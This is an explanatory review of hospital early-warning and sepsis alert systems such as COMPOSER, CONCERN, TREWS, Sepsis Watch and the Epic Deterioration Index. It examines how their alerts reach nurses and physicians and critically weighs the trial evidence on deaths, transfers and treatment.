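Stanford tested an alert for sepsis with organ damage. The software looked for a sign of suspected infection, a sign of organ dysfunction and at least three signs of inflammation throughout the body. Researchers who reviewed charts judged 61% of the alerts correct, about four times the share at Barnes-Jewish in 2011, though the two hospitals were predicting different things.

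The alert went out as a text page, so it could reach people who were not using the patient record. It showed the bed number and the latest vital signs. Every page went to the crisis nurses, who have intensive care training and circulate through the hospital helping with deteriorating patients. The physicians treating medical patients also got the page, but surgeons and several other services had opted out. Everyone who received it had to go to the bedside and discuss whether the patient had severe sepsis. The physician then wrote the orders, and the nurse found whatever help was needed and documented the decision. If no physician was available, the crisis nurse could order blood cultures and a repeat lactate test, but not antibiotics.

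Researchers at Stanford randomized 1,123 patients to a live or a silent alert. Within three hours, 35% of patients with live alerts and 37% of those with silent ones had a new antibiotic order. Deaths were also similar, at 6.2% and 6.8%. The researchers had hoped live alerts would increase antibiotic orders by 4 percentage points. The data are compatible with anything from about 7 points fewer to 4 points more, so that increase is only just within the range.

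Two thirds of the patients were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics when the alert fired. The alert used physicians' orders as well as vital signs and blood tests, so in some cases it was probably reacting to a physician who already suspected an infection. Many physicians said they had not used the recommended set of sepsis orders because nothing about the patient had really changed. Stanford had made the alert stricter to avoid false alarms, and patients tend to meet strict criteria once their illness is obvious.

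Earlier warning would not have solved every problem. The researchers surveyed the physicians of 26 patients whose charts confirmed severe sepsis. Only two of the physicians had given the recommended volume of fluid. The others had not, mainly because they feared overloading the patient's circulation. A nurse can bring such a physician to the bedside, but a sepsis page provides no information that would help resolve a disagreement about treatment.

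The trial was supposed to include 3,000 patients. The hospital's quality committee stopped it early so that every eligible patient could have the alert, although nobody had shown that the alert helped. As a result, the trial lost most of its power to detect a modest effect.

### Mount Sinai: more escalation, fewer deaths

Mount Sinai's *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024) reports a trial led by Levin on four medical and surgical units in New York. Machine learning software sent alerts to either the patient's own team or the rapid response team, depending on the predicted risk, and clinicians could decide how to respond. On the control units, the software generated alerts but did not send them. The analysis covered 2,740 patients admitted between July 2019 and March 2020.

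The researchers expected the alerts to reduce escalations to a higher level of care. Escalations occurred 12.3 times per 1,000 patient days with the alerts and 11.3 times without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the rate was 43% higher with the alerts. Clinicians also ordered heart and blood pressure drugs for more patients in the alert group (16.1% compared with 11.3%). But fewer patients in the alert group died in hospital or within 30 days (7% compared with 9.3% of the control group). The adjusted relative risk of death was 0.76, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.99.

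These results are consistent with each other if the alerts led clinicians to treat and transfer patients sooner. A higher transfer rate would then be part of how the system works, not a sign that it failed. Kollef and colleagues had the same concern about interpreting their own primary outcome, because a deteriorating patient may need an early transfer.

But the evidence is weak. Each patient's group depended on their first unit, and with only four units, one good or bad ward could account for the difference in deaths. The difference in escalations grew from 9% to 43% after adjustment, which suggests that the two groups of patients were quite different. The interval for deaths just excludes no effect, and mortality was a secondary outcome.

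The exclusions are another possible source of bias. The trial excluded patients with orders against resuscitation or intubation, according to Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations. Response team visits often lead to conversations about such orders. If the researchers excluded patients who got an order after an alert, the alert group would have lost some of the patients most likely to die. If they applied the rule only at admission, it would not have caused this bias.

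In his editorial on the trial, *Moving from in silico to in clinico evaluations of machine learning-based interventions*, Weissman (2024) welcomes evidence from real care, which he considers scarce for machine-learning models. He also warns that deterioration alerts direct resources toward some patients and away from others. Kaiser's researchers checked for this by also counting deaths among patients without alerts.

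### Direct alerts at RWJBarnabas

Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee began checking the Epic Deterioration Index at RWJBarnabas's main hospital in New Brunswick in February 2023. The committee wanted to limit administrative work and avoid delays, so it decided against alerting the bedside nurse or the attending physician, who would often have had to call the rapid response team anyway.

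The first version sent alerts too often, so the committee divided the scores into three bands. Only scores in the highest band, 60 or more out of 100, send a text message to the team's phones, with the main reason for the alert. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sends no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The high cutoff keeps the workload down but misses many patients, since Edelson and colleagues found that the index missed nearly half of deteriorations even at a lower cutoff of 54.

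Even with the alerts, more than 60% of high-risk stays had no rapid response activation. The software presumably suppressed some of the messages, and in other cases a nurse may have looked at the patient and decided against a full response.

Activations rose by 12.2 percentage points and deaths fell by 4.5, but the extra activations are too few to explain the fall on their own. If the extra visits had gone to patients with the original average risk of death, 23.1%, and had prevented every death among them, the death rate would have fallen by only 2.8 points. The 18% reduction in the adjusted odds of death corresponds to a fall of about 3.3 points. The teams may have visited sicker patients than average, and they may have reached others earlier than before. But no response team saves everyone, so much of the improvement probably came from something else.

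Several other changes could have contributed to the result. RWJBarnabas Health gives part of the credit to the staff training and record alerts that came with the messages. Andy Anderson, its chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the project had shown the need to standardize the response teams and have a full team available around the clock. If a hospital used to have a thin team at night, fuller staffing could save lives even without a risk score.

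Deaths may also have been falling already. In June 2024, the nursing leadership organization AONL summarized a news report under the title *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*. The summary attributes the two-year reduction to the deterioration index and a sepsis alert, and mentions a new process for reviewing deaths. But one hospital started using the index in May 2023, three more followed later that year, and it went live across the system only in March 2024. Most of the hospitals had therefore used it for about three months by June. If deaths did fall by 20% in two years, the messages to response teams can't have caused most of the fall. The hospitals were also finishing a move to Epic's record software, due to end in October 2024.

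Changes in record keeping could also distort the results. Staff who know that a score depends on their entries may record vital signs and nursing assessments more often, which gives a patient more chances to reach a score of 60 briefly. The high-risk group would then include more patients with mild illness, and its death rate would fall even if care had not improved. Risk adjustment would correct for this only if the records accurately showed how ill these patients were.

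RWJBarnabas could test its explanation with data it already has. If the death rate fell just as much among patients whose scores peaked at 58 or 59, who triggered no message, the messages were not responsible. Because the start was staggered, RWJBarnabas could also compare the first four hospitals with the others during the same months of 2023.

The study's rise in activations without a rise in intensive care admissions can't prove that early bedside care prevents unnecessary transfers, although Pennic claims it does. Anderson told Southwick that the alerts help get patients into intensive care sooner, so the teams may have moved much the same patients earlier. Or they may have prevented some transfers and prompted an equal number of others.

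### Sepsis Watch and the phone call

Duke's Sepsis Watch also relies on rapid response nurses, but they watch a screen instead of waiting for a page. It began in November 2018 in Duke University Hospital's emergency department, which has about 80,000 visits a year. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes the system's deep learning model, a large network of simple calculations that learns patterns from data. The developers trained it on 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours.

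An emergency department is a good place for such a model because sepsis is common there. More than 20% of the adults admitted through this one develop sepsis by Duke's definition. At that rate, about 64% of alerts from the score in the earlier Bayes example would be correct, compared with 18% on ordinary wards.

The nurse sees the patients and their risks on a dashboard, reads the chart of anyone who looks worrying and phones the emergency physician. The physician decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. According to Duke Health, that decision starts two timers, at three and six hours, and the nurse uses the dashboard to check that staff complete each recommended step in time.

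Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Watkins of the research institute Data & Society studied these nurses in the ethnographic report *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They describe the phone call as skilled and sometimes uncomfortable work. A nurse from outside the department had to warn a busy physician about a patient the physician was already treating, and the model gave no clear reasons to pass on. Nurses had to judge when to call and how to phrase the warning, and they used the patient's chart to give it some clinical meaning. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the new tool disrupted established roles and the nurses had to restore the connections. They argue that this work is essential and easily overlooked.

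If they are right, another hospital could buy the model and still not get Duke's results, because the nurses' standing with physicians doesn't come with the software. But the study can't show how much the calls mattered to patients. The researchers were also not entirely outsiders, since Elish co-authored Duke's own account of the project, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) states that Duke paid for Sepsis Watch, while separate funding from foundations and an AI ethics fund supported the evaluation by Data & Society.

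In the main published result, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that Duke has doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1, the sepsis measure that US hospitals report to CMS. This part covers early treatment steps such as blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. Nurses who follow a timer and remind physicians about unfinished steps could well double compliance, even if the model found no patients the physicians had missed.

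The Sepsis Watch result is a process measure from a before-and-after comparison, and the registered study has the same limits. MedPath, which republishes trial registrations, lists 32,003 patients in a single group, with completion of the treatment steps as the primary outcome. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments at Duke Raleigh and Duke Regional in June 2019, before it had results on deaths. The institute's description of the model lists the evaluation of clinical outcomes as still under way.

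### Duke's deterioration pages

In May 2025, Duke went back to sending alerts for general deterioration. Its automatic NEWS warning had worn out the ward nurses, so the new pages go to nurses whose job is to look for patients in trouble. At Duke University Hospital, they go to the charge nurse of the Patient Response Team. *Two-Year Outcomes of an Electronic Health Record Integrated Rapid Response Team Model* (Tart, Kester and colleagues, 2023) describes this central service, which the hospital had already set up to respond early to deterioration and reduce unexpected transfers.

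The page gives the patient's record number and bed, the risk category and the time of the calculation. It does not explain why the risk is high, so the nurse has to open the chart to find out. The New Jersey messages include a reason, and DIHI plans to add one at Duke by flagging recent clinical problems. A reason could save the nurse time and make a call to the physician easier, but a misleading flag could focus attention on the wrong problem.

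Duke Raleigh, which started in January 2026, has the most fully described procedure. The rounding nurse reviews the chart and then briefly assesses the patient in person. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls a rapid response, talks with the attending physician, and brings in critical care staff if necessary. If the patient's condition is concerning but not actively deteriorating, the nurse tells the bedside nurse and the physician on first call. In both cases, the nurse writes a note and keeps the patient on the rounding list for the next 24 hours.

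That last step addresses the timing problem at Barnes-Jewish, where many patients deteriorated long after the alert. It also provides repeat visits, which make a six-hour gap between pages safer.

Duke Regional planned to start in spring 2026, with pages going to an Early Nurse Intervention Team. After reviewing a patient's chart, the team's nurses will add the patient to a prioritized list so they can visit the sickest patients first when several pages arrive together. If a nurse is concerned after the visit, they will call the bedside nurse and the first-call physician, as at Raleigh.

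Duke had published no patient outcomes for these pages by April 2026. DIHI is working with the university's population health researchers on an evaluation and hopes to reduce rapid response events, transfers to intensive care, time in intensive care and hospital deaths. The goal of fewer rapid response events conflicts with the procedure at Raleigh, which requires the nurse to call a rapid response for any patient who is actively deteriorating. RWJBarnabas reported a rise in these calls as a sign that its system was working. Duke's count could rise because nurses are finding patients earlier or fall because they are preventing emergencies, so deaths will be easier to interpret.

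## Scores shown to the bedside nurse

Duke and RWJBarnabas send their alerts to nurses who have no regular patients. Hospitals have to pay for those extra nurses, whereas every patient already has a bedside nurse. Alerting ward staff has a poor record, since the automatic NEWS warning at Duke and the sepsis pilot at UCHealth both failed. But researchers have linked lower mortality to two systems that bedside nurses see. COMPOSER is a sepsis pop-up for emergency nurses in San Diego, and CONCERN is a colored icon shown to nurses and physicians at four hospitals in the northeastern United States.

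### Why tell the bedside nurse first

Gabriel Wardi, an emergency physician who helped develop COMPOSER, told Dorothy Brooks of Relias Media that his hospital chose to alert nurses because they often have the most contact with patients. Emergency nurses at UC San Diego have at most four patients each, while a physician may have more than a dozen. Nurses also open charts more often, so they see a pop-up sooner. Physicians already get so many pop-ups that they can easily miss another.

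A nurse at the bedside can compare the score with the patient's condition. The systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses often recognize deterioration by intuition rather than through routine vital signs. The nurse can also repeat the measurements immediately and, if the hospital has standing orders for it, draw blood for cultures or a lactate test before a physician arrives.

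The alert may also interrupt a nurse who is giving another patient a drug. If the flagged patient needs antibiotics, the nurse has to persuade a physician to prescribe them. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* that nurses have trouble explaining or justifying a worry based on subtle signs, especially when the vital signs are unchanged or a model has not reached its threshold. A high score gives the nurse something objective to show the physician. By the same logic, a score just below the threshold could make the physician less likely to believe a worried nurse.

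Telling a nurse may also achieve nothing, as Bailey and colleagues found when they paged charge nurses at Barnes-Jewish.

### How COMPOSER works

COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. It uses more than 150 variables covering vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current medications.

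Most models produce a score for any patient, however strange the data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can withhold its score. The software condenses the patient's data into a shorter set of numbers and compares these with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the new patient doesn't resemble either collection closely enough, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Otherwise, it passes the numbers to the part of the network that calculates the risk. A mistyped temperature or many missing blood tests could make a case indeterminate.

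In tests on past emergency records, COMPOSER labeled 14–16% of predictions indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 7–10% for patients with it. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis stayed indeterminate throughout the period when the model should have flagged them. At a second health system, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms per hour of patient care than a simpler neural network. But its positive predictive value was 13.4%, compared with 13.0% for the simpler network. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with the large drop in false alarms, because the researchers set both models to the same sensitivity.

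About half of COMPOSER's false alarms were for patients with another serious problem, such as a need for mechanical ventilation or an infection without organ damage. A nurse's visit to one of these patients may still have been useful.

An indeterminate patient doesn't trigger the pop-up, so the nurse can't tell the case from a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat the two differently. Among other things, they suggest recommending further blood tests when too many results are missing.

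### What the nurse and physician see

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pop-up that went live in December 2022. It appears when an emergency nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, and it lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that sepsis treatment or tests are already in progress, or that the nurse will notify the physician immediately. The first answer silences the alert for 8 hours and the other two for 12. A nurse who decides to notify the physician can send a secure message from the pop-up.

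The physician gets a small blue cross in the record instead of a pop-up when the patient crosses the threshold. Wardi describes the cross as a much subtler signal. A physician who notices it can act without waiting for the nurse.

The two departments together see about 270 patients a day, and the software produced about eight alerts a day, or 1.65 per nurse per month. The number was low partly because the software sent no alert once staff had started the sepsis treatment steps. Wardi said the team wanted to help with uncertain cases, not with patients who arrive with a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure.

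Nurses at UC San Diego closed only 5.9% of the alerts without answering, and in more than half of their answers they said they would notify the physician. Nurses in SCREEN responded less reliably. The commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* attributes the high response rate at UC San Diego to staff involvement in designing the system. Nurses helped design the pop-up, and physicians spent months checking silent alerts before launch. But an alert that comes once or twice a month is also much easier to answer than one that comes every shift.

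### Fewer deaths than the forecast

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after. They used the earlier months to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER, rather than comparing the two death rates directly. The forecast accounted for the season, trends over time, the number of emergency patients, COVID-19 and how ill the patients were.

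| Outcome in patients with sepsis | Before launch | Forecast without COMPOSER (95% interval) | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| All sepsis treatment steps completed | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics within 3 hours | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3–84.4%) | 84.6% |
| Recommended fluids within 3 hours | 54.2% | 53.9% (48.9–58.8%) | 59.3% |
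| Transfer to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2%) | 31.8% |

The death rate was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% interval, 0.3 to 3.5 points). This is a 17% relative reduction, or 22 additional survivors in five months.

More than half of the reduction, 1.1 points, is a rise in the death rate that the statistical model predicted but that didn't happen. The actual death rate fell by only 0.8 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some rise was plausible, because the months after launch ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the model's estimate of winter's effect came from early 2021 and the winter of 2021–22, both during the pandemic. If the model didn't fully separate the effect of COVID-19 from that of the season, it would have predicted too many deaths for the milder winter that followed.

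The number of alerts also makes the result hard to explain. There were about 1,120 alerts after launch, or 235 a month, and in earlier tests one COMPOSER alert in five was correct. At that rate, the pop-up would have identified only about 225 of the 1,152 patients with sepsis. About 26 of those 225 would have died at the forecast death rate, so the alerts would have had to prevent 22 of those 26 deaths to account for the result. The alerts may have been more accurate in live use, and the flagged patients may have been sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis, which could have helped patients who never triggered an alert.

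The evidence for earlier treatment is mixed too. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify the physician than when the nurse closed the alert without answering. The researchers consider this a plausible explanation for how the alerts saved lives. But nurses presumably promised to call about the patients who looked most obviously infected, and physicians would have treated those patients sooner anyway. Antibiotics also came about as early when the nurse answered that treatment was already in progress, although Taj and colleagues say treatment was faster only when the nurse promised to call.

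The study had no control group from the same months, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients. Staff training began before launch and continued afterwards, so the effect of the pop-up can't be separated from that of the training, although the researchers say no other quality improvement projects were running at the time. They did not study patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so any harm from unnecessary antibiotics is unknown. Taj and colleagues rate the study at moderate risk of bias. The rise in completed treatment steps is more convincing than the fall in deaths, because it hardly depends on the forecast and occurred in both departments.

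COMPOSER's alert reaches the nurse as a pop-up, and the nurse judges it before a physician hears about it. This combines a pop-up with nurse-mediated review, so it makes little sense to compare the two as alternatives. UC San Diego never tested the same pop-up on physicians, so the study can't show whether choosing nurses made a difference. It does show that nurses will answer a pop-up if it is rare and requires a decision they can make.

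### Nurses' worry as data

CONCERN uses nurses' behavior to predict deterioration. Suppose that at midnight, between the ten o'clock and two o'clock rounds, a nurse thinks the woman on the surgical ward looks pale. The nurse takes her blood pressure again, finds it normal and types a comment beside the reading. The woman's NEWS2 score is still 1, and a physician who glances at the chart sees nothing wrong. CONCERN treats the extra reading, its unusual hour and the comment as signs that the nurse may be worried.

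In slides, Dykes (2023), one of the system's developers, reasons that because comments are optional, a nurse who adds one has probably seen something important enough to record. Colleagues rarely read these comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that nurses with paper charts could circle a value in red or put a colored sheet at the front, and that electronic records lack an equivalent. The timing of a test can be as informative as its result. David Albers, another developer, told Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, that one early surprise was how much a measurement such as a white blood cell count revealed when it was taken at an odd hour, like two in the morning.

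Wan and colleagues used records from intensive care units at 208 US hospitals to try to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. A model based only on how often staff recorded each kind of observation had a C statistic of 0.67, the same as a standard score based on vital signs. Combining the two raised it to 0.71. The positive predictive value was 12% for the vital-sign score, 19% for the counts and 26% for the combination.

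The counts therefore contain information that vital signs do not, but not all of it reflects intuition. Patients who died or had a cardiac arrest had 38 heart rate entries on average, compared with 25 for other patients. Some of the difference must come from rules that require closer monitoring of patients already known to be very ill. *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes*, a 2026 study of heart attack patients, found a similar gain, from 0.71 to 0.76, and called it clinically modest.

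### A colored icon for the whole team

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes a colored icon beside the patient's name on the patient list, the main screen that staff see when they log in. The icon appears once a patient has been in hospital for 24 hours, and the software updates it every hour. Green means a low risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours, yellow an increased risk and red a high risk. Every nurse, physician, nurse practitioner and physician assistant on the patient's team can see the icon, and double-clicking it opens a screen that explains the prediction.

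The icon is a passive display, and the hospitals kept their existing rules about when to call for help. Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, said in KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes* that the system does not tell staff what to do.

The bedside nurse probably learns less from the icon than anyone else, because it reflects the nurse's own worry. A physician, or a nurse starting the next shift, learns from it that someone has been watching the patient unusually closely. This makes it easier for the bedside nurse to persuade the physician, who may have seen the red icon before the nurse calls.

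### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in two health systems, each with one academic and one community hospital. Staff saw the icon only for patients on 37 of the units. The trial ran for a year in each system, between October 2020 and October 2022. Both groups of units went through the same phases of the pandemic, so the result depends less on adjusting for it than SCREEN's does.

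The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays:

| Outcome | Icon shown | No icon | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
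| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

Rossetti and colleagues report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 means they were 8.6% shorter. Readmissions within 30 days did not differ, so there is no sign that hospitals sent patients home too early.

The 36% fall in the risk of death corresponds to a small absolute change because few patients died even without the icon. Without it, 9.5 of every 1,000 patients died, and with it 5.5 did. That is 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays, a drop of about 42% before adjustment. NEJM Clinician expresses the same difference as one death prevented for every 250 patients.

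CONCERN's absolute reduction in deaths is similar to those of much more elaborate programs. Kaiser's researchers estimated 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible stays, and SCREEN's estimate works out to about 5. CONCERN's relative reduction is more than twice as large as theirs, mainly because the study counted so few deaths in its control group.

The death count is low for two reasons. The researchers excluded patients who were receiving palliative care or had orders against resuscitation or intubation, and these patients account for many hospital deaths. The researchers also counted a death only if it was the patient's first event. In both groups, the deaths, cardiac arrests, sepsis cases, transfers and uneventful discharges add up to the total number of stays, so each stay appears only once. A patient who went to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer, not a death.

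This way of counting weakens the main result. If even 10% of the patients with sepsis later died, the mortality figures leave out about 150 deaths in each group. If the icon led staff to move dying patients to intensive care sooner, the count would have fallen without anyone being saved. The adjusted ratios correspond to roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers in the icon group. Earlier transfers could explain the whole reduction only if nearly all of those extra transferred patients died, which is unlikely. A count of all hospital deaths in each group would show whether the reduction is real.

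The exclusions could also have biased the comparison, as at Mount Sinai. The analysis excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the counted events, even if staff wrote the order after the icon turned red.

Randomization put 12 intensive care units in the control group and 9 in the icon group, and the control patients had slightly more chronic illness. The analysis adjusted for both. Many patients moved between units with and without the icon, so the researchers assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient deteriorated on a control ward and died after a move to a unit with the icon, the death was counted in the icon group. Physicians who worked on both kinds of unit could have carried habits from one to the other. Such mixing usually makes a real effect look smaller.

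As at Mount Sinai, more transfers and fewer deaths are consistent with earlier treatment, but the CONCERN trial did not report what clinicians did after seeing a yellow or red icon. At Vanderbilt, clinicians almost never acted on a passive display of suicide risk. CONCERN's icon may have worked better because it was on a screen the whole team saw at every login and because it could stay red for days. Wan and colleagues, who include two of CONCERN's developers, list training, implementation, visual design and the algorithm as possible reasons for CONCERN's success.

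Published reactions have been mostly favorable, and some have overstated the result. Albers told Casey that he cared most about a 12% increase in patients who left the hospital alive. That figure appears to be the difference in how quickly patients went home. The share who left alive without any of the counted events rose from 91.6% to 93.1%. Peter Liu, reviewing the trial for JournalFeed, found little to criticize but advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting the system.

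Several other hospitals have since started using CONCERN, and Columbia DBMI, the university department behind it, offers a toolkit for new sites. A hospital that adopts it will need to check that extra entries still reflect nurses' concern, as they did in the trial. Rossetti and colleagues warn that nursing practices may differ in other countries. Practices could also change within one hospital. For example, if a wearable sensor recorded the surgical patient's blood pressure every ten minutes, a reading at midnight would not indicate whether her nurse was worried.

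## Scores that physicians must confirm or discuss

Staff can ignore CONCERN's colored icon for a whole shift without giving a reason. Other hospitals require the physician to respond to the score or discuss it with the nurse. This can avoid a handover, because a physician who agrees that a patient may have sepsis can prescribe antibiotics immediately. But a physician may agree and then be called away before prescribing anything, so some hospitals check whether treatment followed.

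### TREWS and the recorded opinion

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), a study of clinicians who used TREWS, reports that the model was trained on five years of records from three hospitals. The model accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis and uses clinicians' behavior to improve its later predictions. After feedback from clinicians, the developers changed the version at the study hospital so that it sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. The surgical patient's two o'clock readings might not have triggered an alert, since she was alert and her blood pressure, though lower, was still above 100.

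The alert leads the clinician to a TREWS page in the patient record, where they confirm or dismiss suspected sepsis. If the clinician confirms it, the page helps staff order the recommended treatment and track the remaining steps.

Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits at five hospitals and issued 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits. Clinicians recorded an opinion on 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually, a better response than physicians gave in SCREEN.

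Clinicians confirmed sepsis for 38% of the alerts they evaluated, while older alerts with similar criteria at other hospitals had been right less than 20% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because seeing the alert may make a clinician more inclined to diagnose sepsis, and a tired clinician may dismiss it to get on with other work.

### What the TREWS cohort compared

The main study of outcomes followed 590,736 patients at the five hospitals. The Johns Hopkins researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the rest, a relative difference of 18.7% according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

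All 6,877 patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, so the study compared quick confirmation with slow or no confirmation, rather than hospitals with and without the system. Even without alerts, patients whose physicians recognize sepsis early would probably do better than those whose physicians recognize it late.

An invented example shows how much mortality can differ between patients with and without quick confirmation, even if confirming the alert saves nobody. Suppose TREWS flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. In 700 the infection is obvious, and 10% of them die. The other 300 have confusing symptoms, and 20% of them die. Physicians confirm 80% of the obvious cases within three hours but only 40% of the confusing ones. Of the 680 patients with a quick confirmation, 80 die, or 11.8%. Of the other 320, 50 die, or 15.6%. Mortality is 25% lower with quick confirmation because more of those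 patients had obvious infections.

To deal with this problem, the researchers excluded patients who were already on antibiotics, which removed the cases that physicians had recognized without help. They also adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. Roy Adams, a co-author who specializes in causal inference, told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. According to Freethink, one factor is hard to measure: a small or overwhelmed care team may leave an alert waiting more than three hours and may also give worse care in other ways.

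Adjustment works only if the data record which cases were confusing. For example, *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (2025) compared survival among 590 patients with sepsis by whether they got every step of SEP-1, the US sepsis measure. At first, those who did appeared more likely to survive. But the patients who missed steps were older and sicker, and more of them had no fever, impaired mental status or another acute illness at the same time. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, many of which they could find only by reading the charts in detail, the apparent benefit disappeared. The TREWS analysis may have captured more of these differences, but this example is a good reason not to take 18.7% as the effect of answering an alert.

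The comparison could also miss some of the system's benefit, because if a physician sees the alert and immediately treats the patient without recording an opinion, the alert counts as unconfirmed.

No randomized trial appears to have settled whether TREWS alerts save lives. Taj and colleagues still classed the TREWS evidence as non-randomized in 2026. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) nevertheless calls the cohort a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality. It credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensivists who helped design it. Their involvement may explain why clinicians answered so many alerts, but it does not show that the alerts saved lives.

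### Stanford's huddle

Stanford's sepsis pages to crisis nurses and physicians had not changed care. For general deterioration, it later tried a different arrangement that alerted both the nurse and the physician. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), the study protocol, explains why. Nurses at Stanford spend most of the day on one unit with a computer on wheels. Physician teams look after an average of 12 patients across several units and read the record on mobile devices. If only the nurse had been alerted, the nurse would have had to track down a physician. A physician alerted alone might have been on another floor and unaware of what had changed at the bedside.

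The hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index and set the threshold at 65 out of 100. In a test on 6,232 earlier admissions, about one in five alerts at this threshold was correct, and the alerts caught about one in five of the events that Stanford wanted to predict 6 to 18 hours ahead. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and the physician both received an alert with an instruction to hold a huddle, a short structured conversation. They used a checklist to go through possible reasons for the deterioration, then considered what might prevent it and what to do if the patient got worse.

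The nurse and physician did not have to order anything. If the surgical patient's score had reached 65, her nurse could have described the new fever and the physician could have raised the possibility of a bowel leak. They might have agreed on a scan, or on another set of vital signs in an hour.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the huddles on four general medical units between January 2021 and November 2022. Of 9,896 patients with full data, 771 reached the threshold. That is just over one patient a day across the four units, so discussing each one is feasible.

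### Finding the jump at 65 points

The 771 patients were much sicker than the others, so Gallo and colleagues used regression discontinuity instead of comparing the two groups directly. They compared patients whose scores peaked just below 65 with those whose scores peaked just above it.

Suppose that without alerts, 22% of patients whose highest score is 61 need an escalation of care, such as a transfer to intensive care. The share is 24% at 62, 26% at 63 and 28% at 64, so the expected share at 65 is 30%. Suppose the hospital sends alerts from 65 upwards, and the shares are 20% at 65, 22% at 66, 24% at 67 and 26% at 68. The risk still rises with the score, but it drops 10 percentage points below the expected level at the threshold, and that drop is the estimated effect of the alert. Comparing the two groups' averages, 25% below the threshold and 23% above it, would show a difference of only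 2 percentage points because the alerted patients were sicker to begin with.

The real analysis fitted a line on each side of 65 and gave more weight to patients close to it. It used 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to the units, those whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold:

| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation (rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest) | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
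| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Any escalation or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |

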